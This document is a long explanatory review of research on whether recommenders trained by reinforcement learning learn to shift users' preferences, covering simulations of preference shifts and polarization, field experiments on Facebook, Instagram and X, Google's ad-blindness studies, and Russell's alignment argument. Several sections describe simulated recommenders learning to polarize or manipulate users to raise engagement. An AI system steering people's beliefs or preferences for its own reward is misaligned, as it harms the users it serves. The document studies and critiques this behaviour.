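Many outside researchers study simulated users because they rarely have access to a company's records and nobody can observe a person's preferences directly. In two such studies, recommenders trained by reinforcement learning raised engagement by changing what the simulated users wanted. The researchers had written the rules by which those users change, so the studies show that a learner will exploit such rules where they exist, but not that real people follow them.

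### A user on a circle

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's preferences as a vector u, a list of numbers that can change at every step. Each item is a vector x of the same kind, and the user's engagement with it is the product of the two:

engagement = u · x

In the experiments, each vector has length 1 and lies in a plane, so a single angle describes it, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between user and item. A user at 130° has an engagement of 1 with an item at 130°, 0 with an item at 220° and −0.77 with an item at 270°.

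At each step the user picks one item from a slate, usually one that matches her preferences, and then her preferences change. Carroll and colleagues adapted the rule for how they change from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes. The user expects future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one, and she tends to adopt preferences that such slates would satisfy. For example, a user whose feed is full of sport expects more sport, which gives her a reason to like it.

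Some preferences also let a recommender get more engagement, because users who hold them choose more predictably. The simulated users start with preferences near 130°, but they choose more predictably around 80° and much more predictably around 270°.

A real company couldn't observe any of this, so Carroll and colleagues propose learning it from ordinary logs before deploying a new recommender. They train a neural network to predict each user's next choice. The network estimates the user's current preferences, and a fixed formula turns the estimate into a probability for each item on the slate. To predict choices well, the network has to learn how preferences change. It can then be used to simulate users. The new recommender picks a slate, the network supplies a likely choice, both are added to the history, and the process repeats.

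In the tests, the network estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules. But the method assumes that the company knows roughly how preferences lead to choices, and different preferences can sometimes produce the same choices.

### Scoring a change in taste

Engagement alone can't reveal a bad shift, because a user whose tastes the system has completely overwritten may still be highly engaged. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare her preferences with those she would have had under some trusted alternative, which they call "safe" shifts:

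D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picked at step t, uₜ is what she wanted at that step, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what she would have wanted under the alternative. E is the expected value. Suppose a recommender has moved a user's preferences from 130° to 270°, and she picks an item at 270°. The item is worth 1 by her present preferences and −0.77 by her original ones, so that step adds the difference, 1.77, to D.

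Carroll and colleagues use two alternatives. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is what they call natural preference shifts, the preferences she would have developed under a recommender that picks at random.

The formula compares the value of items, so it can miss a change in preferences. If a user's preferences move from 130° to 190° while she picks items at 160°, those items are worth 0.87 to her both before and after, so D is zero even though her preferences have shifted by 60°.

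### What the recommenders did

Carroll and colleagues trained a myopic recommender, with a discount factor of 0, and another with a discount factor of 0.99. Both moved users' preferences towards the same region, but the myopic one did so much less strongly. Under a random recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. The table shows how the items users picked score under three sets of preferences, and includes versions of both trained recommenders that were penalized for inducing shifts.

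| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Penalized myopic | Penalized reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Her initial ones | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Her "natural" ones | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The reinforcement learning policy produced the most engagement, but its items had about zero value when judged by users' initial preferences. Its sum was 35 per cent lower than the myopic policy's, which was 40 per cent lower than the penalized reinforcement learning policy's.

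The second comparison is partly circular. The penalty subtracts a multiple of D from engagement for each of the two alternatives. Write r for engagement, r₀ for the items' value by initial preferences and rₙ for their value by natural ones. With a multiple of one third for each, the training target is

r − ⅓(r − r₀) − ⅓(r − rₙ) = ⅓(r + r₀ + rₙ)

This is a third of the sum in the table's last row, so apart from slight discounting, the penalized policy was trained on the same score used to rank it first. The 35 per cent gap doesn't have this problem, since neither policy in that comparison was trained on the sum. However, both percentages depend on an arbitrary zero point, so adding a constant to every score would change them without changing the ranking.

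The penalty cut engagement under reinforcement learning by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but Kuaishou reported a rise of only 0.45 per cent in app opens as a success. Engagement with the penalty was about 8 per cent lower than under the myopic policy, which is closer to what most services use.

A company would have to train and score its recommender with the learned network instead of the true users. A penalized policy trained that way scored 15.52 with the true users, close to the 16.05 in the table. An unpenalized one scored 3.36. The network's estimates ranked the two policies correctly, but the estimate for the unpenalized policy, the one that most needed flagging, was 7.17, more than double its score with the true users.

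### Tampering with a news reader

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) named the problem "user tampering" and gave it a causal definition in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, first circulated in 2021. User tampering occurs when a recommender changes a user's opinions as part of a policy that maximizes long-term engagement.

They begin with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each decision to the things it affects and from those to the reward. A naive diagram of a recommender contains only recommendations, recorded behaviour and rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans use two students to show what it leaves out. Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.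 The diagram therefore needs a variable for opinions that the system doesn't observe, and once it is there, a second route to reward appears:

recommendation → user's opinions → later clicks → reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if influencing opinions along this route can raise the expected reward. A recommender *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have if trained the same way in a world where recommendations couldn't affect opinions.

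That second definition is broad enough to cover a recommender that leads people to enjoy better journalism. Read literally, it would also cover a myopic model that adjusts to a user's changed tastes, even though the model gained nothing by causing the change.

In the experiment, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns a reward of 1 for each click. The simulated user consists of three click probabilities, one for each type of source. A "strong left" user clicks on left-wing posts 40 per cent of the time and on the others 10 per cent of the time. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 75 per cent. Left-wing posts have the same effect on a right-wing user's probability of clicking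 on right-wing posts, and centrists don't change.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning agent on five such users. With left-wing users, its policy went through three phases:

- In roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts, and the clicks revealed what sort of user it had.
- In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, which she seldom clicked.
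- In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts to a user who had become keener on them.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists what they already liked. It followed the same pattern with users whose probabilities hadn't occurred in training.

A simplified calculation shows why this increases clicks. Suppose each right-wing post raises the strong left user's probability of clicking a left-wing post by 10 per cent. Thirty left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing posts would bring only 0.7, but they would raise her probability to its ceiling, and the remaining 23 left-wing posts would then bring 17.25, for a total of about 18. The right-wing posts need to come early. The first one brings 0.3 fewer clicks than a left-wing post would and adds 0.04 to each left-wing post after it, so it raises the total only if at least eight of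 those are still to come.

A crude alternative policy, which showed random posts for the first ten steps and then stuck to the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept arriving at the polarizing policy anyway. But ten random posts include three or four from the opposing side on average, so the alternative also polarizes people, though unintentionally. They deliberately chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, even if its advantage is small. They note that the deep networks used in industry might settle on a safe policy and never find the polarizing one.

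### Why borrowed fixes fail

Alignment researchers had already proposed fixes for reward tampering, in which a system alters the function that scores it. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that these fixes don't apply to a recommender that polarizes its users, because it changes how users respond, which is part of the environment. The scoring function stays the same, and a click still earns a reward of 1.

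Several of the fixes require that the hidden quantity (here, the user's opinions) not affect what the system observes next. But a recommender learns from clicks, which the user's opinions determine. Removing that effect would remove the reason for using reinforcement learning.

Another fix that could work in principle is for the company to model the user's preferences at the outset and reward the recommender for the engagement this model predicts, whatever she actually does. Changing her preferences would then not increase the reward. But if she later became interested in politics on her own, the system would keep showing her very little of it. Updating the model would require separating her own changes from those the recommender caused. Carroll and colleagues tried to solve this problem with their random baseline.

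### Who wrote the users?

The agent found the three-phase strategy from a reward for clicks and a long horizon, without the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues needed. Nobody programmed the phases or rewarded polarization. By contrast, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) simulates recommenders built to shift users' beliefs.

In both cases, however, the researchers built the opportunity into the simulation. Carroll and colleagues placed the attractive regions at 80° and 270°, and say they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarization rule on research with real social media users, but call their version greatly simplified. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) argues more generally that modelling choices critically shape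 simulation results.

One such choice is that users cannot leave in either study. Carroll's users must pick something from every slate, and the political feed is always 30 posts long. Suppose instead that each right-wing post carries a 10 per cent chance that the strong left user closes the app. Showing her seven of these posts at the start would cut her expected clicks from 18 to about 9. She gives 12 to a recommender that never tries to change her, so the same learner would have no reason to polarize her.

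A mathematical model in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) points the same way. If a user always clicks, her opinion settles at

η × (innate opinion) + (1 − η) × (opinion in the recommendations)

where η is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the pull of her innate opinion. With η at 0.4, someone who starts at −1 and sees only content at +1 ends up at 0.2, on the other side of the question. If she gradually cuts back her use, she returns to −1. The drift in earlier models depends on a user who keeps clicking.

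These objections limit how widely the results apply, but the simulations still add to the earlier example of two videos. That example showed only that changing a user can increase the recommender's reward, whereas the learners in these studies found out how to do it. Neither simulation can show whether changing users would increase reward on a particular service.

### What would she have wanted anyway?

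Carroll and colleagues' measure relies on the idea of a natural change in preferences. Their ideal is a user who could take in the whole catalogue and fully control how her tastes develop. No such users exist, so the researchers substitute random slates of recommendations, which at least are not chosen strategically.

Random slates still influence users, because they reflect the make-up of the catalogue. If 60 per cent of uploads are celebrity gossip, so is 60 per cent of a random feed, and a user who adapts to her feed will "naturally" come to like gossip. In the experiment the catalogue was even, yet users still drifted towards 80°, where the designers had put an attractive region. The random recommender of Jiang and colleagues also pushed interests to extremes, though slowly. Without a recommender, people would rely on friends, search engines and editors rather than a random feed.

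In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) call the reasoning promising but say "the execution is lacking". They object that some people welcome a change in their preferences. For example, one of the two dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't. A recommender that got him to like them by suggesting easy recipes would be penalized for departing from both baselines. Ashton and Franklin want systems to learn meta-preferences, meaning what people want to want, and to ask for consent before changing them. They concede that a recommender might then influence the meta-preferences themselves.

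Using the user's initial preferences avoids the random feed but can reward the system for preserving harmful preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Scoring by his initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies, but rewards the system for keeping him a believer if he starts out as one. They compared eight ways of choosing which preferences should count, and found that each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the best policy is to do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also limits preference change relative to a reference policy, but holds that the right reference depends on cultural and developmental context.

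The random baseline is defensible as a way to flag recommenders for a closer look, which is all Carroll and colleagues claim for it. They accept that it will flag some harmless ones. It is harder to defend as a training target, because training with a penalty for departing from it rewards a recommender for showing items that suit the preferences a user would have developed under a random feed.

### Language models as users

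Newer simulations use large language models as the users, so researchers don't have to write an equation for how tastes change. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such agents scrolled through pages that offered only action and horror films, then rated 500 random films. Their ratings tended to rise for those two genres, particularly after more than 20 pages, and fall for very different ones. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on a hand-written rule. But language models are trained on human writing, which includes accounts of people growing fond of what they see often, so the agents may be reproducing those accounts.

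In *SimTok*, Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 20 agents five short videos at a time from a conventional recommender that retrained on their responses. The variety of what the agents watched fell sharply at first. It then partly recovered among agents whose prompts gave them motives such as entertainment or escapism, and their satisfaction rose and fell with variety. Variety stayed low among agents that were given personality scores instead. Whether the narrowing lasted depended on how the prompt described the user, much as it depended on the equations in the older studies.

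*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these simulations, with 5,000 agents choosing office products and 20,000 choosing toys over 15 rounds of recommending, choosing and retraining. Generative recommenders, which pick items by generating their identifiers piece by piece, generally narrowed the range of items agents saw less than two older designs did. The agents' profiles changed with their choices but stayed anchored to real purchase histories, which limited how far their tastes could drift.

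Neither SimTok nor this comparison tests the central claim about long horizons, because their recommenders don't train on long-term reward, and both measure what users saw or watched instead of what they came to want. Together they add evidence that feedback loops can narrow a feed without long-term reward, but that the narrowing isn't inevitable or equally strong in every system.

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses a simulator, learned from data, that lowers a user's predicted interest in related items when her history changes. Over ten turns in this simulator, an agent trained by reinforcement learning earned more engagement than two comparison models. Because the comparison ranks the agents by engagement, it can't show whether the agent did better by serving the simulated users' existing interests or by changing them.

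Simulated users may also be too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people on tasks done with an AI assistant. On a 0–100 scale of human likeness, the best simulator scored 76.0 and the people 92.7. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) concludes from this and similar work that such simulators are too agreeable. Those tests didn't involve feeds, but if simulated feed users have the same fault, simulations would overstate how easily a recommender can steer people. A recommender trained on such users would also never learn that steering can drive people away.

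## What have experiments on real users found?

What a service shows people can change how they behave and what they think. Experiments at Google found that ad quality gradually changes how willing people are to click on ads, and experiments on X found that a different feed can slightly shift political attitudes within weeks. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no such shift. All of these studies varied what people saw rather than how far ahead the recommender was trained to optimize, so they are better evidence that feeds can change people than that any recommender has learned to do so.

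### Learning to ignore ads

Google's search ads team studied "ads blindness", in which people become less inclined to click on ads, and its opposite, "sightedness". An ordinary A/B test can't measure either one well. If a group sees more ads and clicks differently, the cause may be the extra ads on the page or a change in people's inclination to click, and the first effect is usually much larger.

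*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to separate the immediate effect of ads from the effect of having seen them earlier. In the first, Google shows two groups different ads for a few months and then shows both groups the same ads. Any difference that remains must come from what they saw earlier. The second method gives results sooner. Each day, Google gives the new treatment to a new random set of users who normally see the standard ads, and compares them with users who have had the new treatment all along. Both groups see the same kind of ads that day, so the comparison shows the effect of earlier exposure.

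*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) plots the results of ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, along a roughly exponential curve. According to the paper, the direction depended on the relevance of the ads users had already seen or clicked and on the quality of the pages those ads led to. The experiments tracked browser cookies, so the results could reflect some peculiarity of people who keep their cookies for months, but the researchers argued that such a bias wouldn't rise and fall with ad quality.

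Google then built the result into its ad auction. Its internal slides, which the US Justice Department published as a court exhibit (Google, 2023), give this formula:

long-term value = bid × predicted click rate − "blindness" cost

The first part is what Google expects to earn from showing the ad now, and the second allows for the effect on later clicking. The slides describe a set of changes, called Melting Pot, that sharply reduced the number of ads by raising this cost. Revenue per page of results fell heavily at first and took several weeks to recover, and total revenue took several months, so a week-long test would have favoured keeping the ads. Google cut the number of search ads on phones by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both the business and users.

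Google measured how its choices changed its users and then optimized for the change. It used no reinforcement learning, but put the findings of long experiments into a formula, much as a feed's designers can set a weight on replies. The longer horizon happened to favour restraint. LinkedIn has studied the same problem. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments designed to measure how members' behaviour evolves under different ads.

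However, someone who stops looking at a site's ads because she finds them usually useless has learned something about the ads, and her preferences may not have changed. These experiments are strong evidence that people adapt to a system, but weaker evidence that the system changes their preferences.

Laboratory studies of displayed ratings come closer to measuring effects on preferences. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three controlled experiments, two of them on television programmes, which tested whether a system's predicted rating pulls people's own ratings towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The same team, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, later summarized the research in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019) as showing a significant influence on both ratings and economic behaviour. A higher rating could mean that a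 viewer enjoyed the programme more, or only that the displayed number affected the number she wrote down. Either way, a recommender that trains on such ratings learns partly from its own predictions. But the influence in these experiments came from a displayed number, and no recommender chose items to change anyone's taste.

### Turning the ranking off

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends. Yet their views on issues, political knowledge and affective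 polarization (hostility towards the other party's supporters) did not change significantly over three months.

According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess, political attitudes also stayed the same in two related experiments, one that reduced posts from like-minded sources and one that reduced reshared posts.

Meta's involvement made some people suspicious of these results. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023) says the company could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and couldn't censor findings. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a more specific objection in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the start of November, Meta introduced 63 emergency "break glass" changes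 to limit the spread of untrustworthy election news. University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, says these cut views of misinformation by at least 24 per cent. The ranked feed therefore contained less misinformation than usual for much of the experiment.

Facebook had announced that it was changing its algorithm. But Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that the researchers hadn't discussed the change widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

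The criticism most seriously weakens the finding that people saw less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. It weakens the null results on attitudes less, because it gives no evidence that the usual ranking would have changed anyone's mind. Still, those null results partly concern an unusual version of the feed.

The experiment could also have missed lasting effects of ranking. Most of these people had presumably used a ranked feed for years before the experiment, and if the ranking had already changed them in a lasting way, turning it off for three months might not undo the change.

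### Turning it on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility in an experiment on 4,965 active US users of X in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological feed, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Before the study, 76 per cent had been using the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the ranking on and of switching it off.

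The table gives the change in percentage points compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on (1,206 people) | Ranking switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
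| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the ranking on moved people's answers 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and 0.12 is a small shift.) Party identification, affective polarization and well-being didn't change significantly in either direction. The effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

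The team thinks the asymmetry arises because people follow accounts they discover in the ranked feed and keep following them after the ranking is switched off. They checked what participants' chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the study. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who hadn't been switched. These lasting follows would also explain the null results at Meta, but the evidence isn't conclusive. People who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't capture, and may react differently to the same posts.

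In reinforcement learning terms, the accounts a person follows are part of the state, and recommendations changed that state in ways that outlasted the experiment. But the study gives no evidence that X's ranker had a long horizon. In 2023 it predicted ten kinds of engagement with each post, such as replying or staying for two minutes. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that the changes in attitude may be a by-product of promoting engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative in that place and period.

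The persistence of followed accounts also matters for YouTube, where the 2019 dispute was about whether recommendations had led people to extreme channels. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, summarize later studies in which viewers often reached such channels through their subscriptions or through links on other sites. This suggests that many viewers went looking for extreme content, and it counts against the idea that the recommender regularly drew in people who had no interest in it. But a viewer may have subscribed to a channel because YouTube once recommended it, and an audit that traces a later visit to her subscription will count that visit as her own choice. To tell whether a recommendation led to the subscription, researchers would need to know how she first found the channel.

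### Do people want what the ranking picks?

Milli and colleagues ran their own audit on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed, and the team collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

The ranked tweets were more partisan than the chronological ones and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations on each measure, and the people who wrote them seemed angrier, by 0.47. After reading them, participants felt worse about the other side by 0.17 standard deviations. When asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, participants rated the ranked selection 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than the chronological political tweets. Twitter's own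 experiments, however, had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer.

Milli and colleagues found that readers of the ranked feed reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The team had expected people to be happier and less angry, because companies choose rankers partly by testing which ones bring people back, and the team assumed that people return to things that make them feel good. Choosing rankers for retention evidently doesn't guarantee a pleasant feed.

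The team also reordered the tweets by what people said they wanted. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mainly by removing tweets from the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. The team had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so the results are weak evidence of what a platform with millions of posts could do.

This audit shows that engagement is an unreliable guide to what people say they want. A recommender could therefore increase engagement without changing anyone's preferences, by showing people things they react to but would rather not see. The audit recorded reactions to single tweets at one point in time, so it can't show lasting change.

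*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hostile posts change people's attitudes beyond the moment of reading. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they scrolled. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The extension left all feeds unchanged for three days, then for seven days moved flagged posts down for some users and added extra ones for others. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

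The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

| | Exposure to flagged posts, compared with control | Change in warmth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer flagged posts (727 people, with controls) | −91.2% | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More flagged posts (529 people, with controls) | +23.1% | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

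Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to at least three years of change in American partisan hostility, which makes them sound larger than if they were described as two points out of a hundred. Both intervals also come close to zero. But the effects went in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them, and most participants hadn't noticed any impact on their experience of X.

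The experiment found no significant effect on engagement, and the team concludes that a platform could probably reduce such posts at little cost to its business. The estimates are too rough to support much confidence in this. People who saw more flagged posts reshared 1.07 per cent of posts, against 0.52 per cent in the control group, and visited X 1.53 times a day, against 1.65, but neither difference was statistically significant. Kuaishou regards a change of 0.01 per cent in retention as meaningful. The experiment's sample was too small to detect the gains or losses that matter to a large platform, so it can't establish whether a recommender trained on engagement would be rewarded for making its users more hostile.

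### What a short test can miss

The gradual curves in Google's ad experiments help explain how much a short study might overlook. Suppose a feed changes an attitude along such a curve, and the half-life is the time it takes to complete half of the eventual change. The share visible by the end of an experiment would then be:

| Length of experiment | Half-life of 30 days | Half-life of one year |
|---|---|---|
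| 7 days (Piccardi and colleagues) | 15% | 1% |
| 7 weeks (Gauthier and colleagues) | 68% | 9% |
| 90 days (about as long as Guess and colleagues) | 88% | 16% |

If a feed would eventually cool someone's feelings towards the other party by 5 points, with half of the remaining change happening each year, those feelings would shift by less than a tenth of a point during a seven-day experiment. The margin of error in Piccardi's experiment was about 2 points. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, so detecting 9 per cent of an effect as reliably as the whole effect would take about 125 times as many.

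The half-lives in this example are invented, and someone could use the same calculation to explain away any null result. A short experiment will also find nothing if the feed has no effect, so a null result isn't evidence of a slow shift. We also can't assume that a small effect after a week keeps growing. In Piccardi's experiment, people who saw fewer flagged posts felt about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale while using the feed, but the survey afterwards found no significant effect on emotions. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deep political identities may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues, which is plausible but can't be confirmed with seven weeks of data.

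Experiments that change the feed for a few thousand people also miss changes in what everyone else posts. If a ranking promotes angry posts, users may learn to write more of them, and these then appear in chronological feeds too. Milli and colleagues point out that comparing the ranked and chronological feeds at one moment would then understate the ranking's influence.

### The missing comparison

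SlateQ's live test on YouTube compared a long-horizon ranker with a myopic one but measured only engagement. The feed experiments surveyed people about their attitudes, but they compared a ranked feed with a chronological one or with an order the researchers had chosen. None of these experiments compares a long-horizon policy with a myopic one on the same platform and then measures people's preferences outside that platform.

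Such an experiment would assign users at random to two recommenders that differ only in how much later engagement counts in training. Each would retrain for months on the responses of its own users. Researchers could then use Google's method to test whether the users had changed, by giving both groups the same feed for a while and checking whether they still choose differently. They could also use surveys outside the service to ask users what they want and whether they are glad of any change.

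Outside researchers can reorder a feed with a browser extension, as Piccardi and colleagues did, but they can't retrain a platform's recommender with a different discount factor. The company would have to run that experiment or let others run it, and whoever runs it would need to measure more than whether users came back.

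## How did alignment researchers treat recommenders?

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, argued that a recommender might learn a strategy for changing its users. Critics of algorithmic power mostly left this idea out. Writers in and around the alignment field described the possibility before YouTube's engineers published their REINFORCE system. But the best-known version of the argument claimed more about the recommenders then in use than anyone had shown, and the people who made it often treated recommenders as a warning about more capable AI, or as practice for dealing with it.

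### Salted snacks and steering

Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017), in *Unknowable Manipulators*, treated the choice of posts on a social network as a reinforcement learning problem. The state includes an estimate of the user's mental state, the actions are the posts the system can show, and the reward is the network's profit or a stand-in for it, such as time spent on the site. Albanie and colleagues argued that a feed could manipulate people with existing technology and without its operator intending it, whereas others had worried about manipulation by a future superintelligence.

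Albanie and colleagues sort manipulation by how easily the target can see through it. A bar owner can ask customers to buy another drink, or put up advertisements of people enjoying one, and in both cases the customers know what he wants. He can also hand out free, heavily salted snacks, which make them thirsty without their realizing why. The researchers call this third-order manipulation and worry about it most. When a feed advertises energy drinks to a tired student before her exams, the ad is only well timed. A feed that learned to disrupt her sleep so that she bought more of the drinks would be using third-order manipulation.

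Their argument relies heavily on an analogy with games. A program trained to play boxing on an Atari console had learned to trap its opponent in a corner, and they expected a system trained on engagement to find similar weaknesses in people. However, a game program can fight the same opponent any number of times, while a recommender gets only one noisy history from each user. Their real-world example, the fake political news of the 2016 US election, doesn't require a long horizon. Its publishers found by trial and error that such stories drew immediate clicks.

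Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, put the relationship in more general terms. They define an intelligent software agent as a program that one can describe as using a model of its environment to pursue its goals, while learning from the results. It picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′)

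Here, s is the present state, s′ is a possible next state, P is the probability of s′ after action a, and U is how much the agent gains from s′. If the environment is a person and U depends on what she does, the agent gains by steering her. It can offer her something she wants, exploit her mental shortcuts, deceive her with clickbait, or make her watch an advertisement before she can continue. Whether this is cooperation or competition depends on how well the agent's goals match hers.

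A myopic recommender meets this definition. Burr and colleagues give the example of one that picks the videos with the highest expected click-through rate, the share of recommendations that users click. Their framework therefore explains why a recommender might steer what someone does now, but not whether training would reward it for changing what that person wants later. They add that an agent can be effective without calculating the consequences of its actions, because its designers may come across a successful rule of thumb through A/B tests or machine learning and keep it.

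### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, took the idea to a larger audience in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. *Book Review* (2020), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, called the book proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. In a passage quoted by zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Russell rejects the obvious view that an algorithm gets more clicks by showing people what they like. "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," he writes. His argument has roughly these steps:

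1. Social media algorithms typically aim to maximize the probability that a user clicks on what she sees.
2. An algorithm can get more clicks from a more predictable user, because it can show her items she is likely to click.
3. What it shows can change her preferences, and people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.
4. Like any rational entity, the algorithm learns to change its environment, in this case the user's mind, to increase its reward.
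5. So it learns to make users more predictable, which can mean making them more extreme.

Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

Step 2 needs a qualification, because making a viewer more predictable helps a system that maximizes clicks only if there is something she reliably clicks. Suppose she would click either of two videos 50 per cent of the time. If her tastes shift so that she clicks one 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, her average interest stays the same, but the site can now get a click 90 per cent of the time by showing her the favourite. If she stopped clicking altogether, she would be perfectly predictable, but the system would get no reward. A system rewarded for accurate predictions, like the one on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, would get more reward in both cases.

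The weakest step is the fourth, because it assumes that the algorithm can learn from the later effects of what it shows.

### Could a click predictor learn this?

Most recommenders in use when the book appeared predicted immediate responses. Four years later, platforms still ranked posts mainly by predicted engagement, according to *Ranking by engagement* (2023). Training on immediate responses doesn't reward a model for later clicks, so step 4 fails unless something else selects for later clicks.

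Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about the most effective ways of doing good, debated the claim in 2021. One user, zdgroff, agreed that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but doubted that existing ones did. zdgroff argued that changing people is hard, so any gain from making them more predictable would probably be too small to distinguish from noise, or tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they already want to click. Another user, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows it to them. This may make them more extreme, but the algorithm doesn't choose the content for that reason.

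In a 2022 interview with the World Economic Forum, Russell said that hundreds of nudges a day can eventually move people a long way in their beliefs and preferences. This makes a large shift more plausible, but it doesn't solve the problem with step 4, because the smaller each nudge is, the harder it is for training to connect it with clicks weeks later.

Defenders of the argument do better to revise it by pointing out that some recommenders did learn from later results. Facebook described its reinforcement learning system for notifications in 2018, and YouTube's papers came out in 2019. A forum user called Flodorner became considerably more worried after reading Facebook's paper, but also noted that the paper didn't show whether a myopic bandit would have worked as well.

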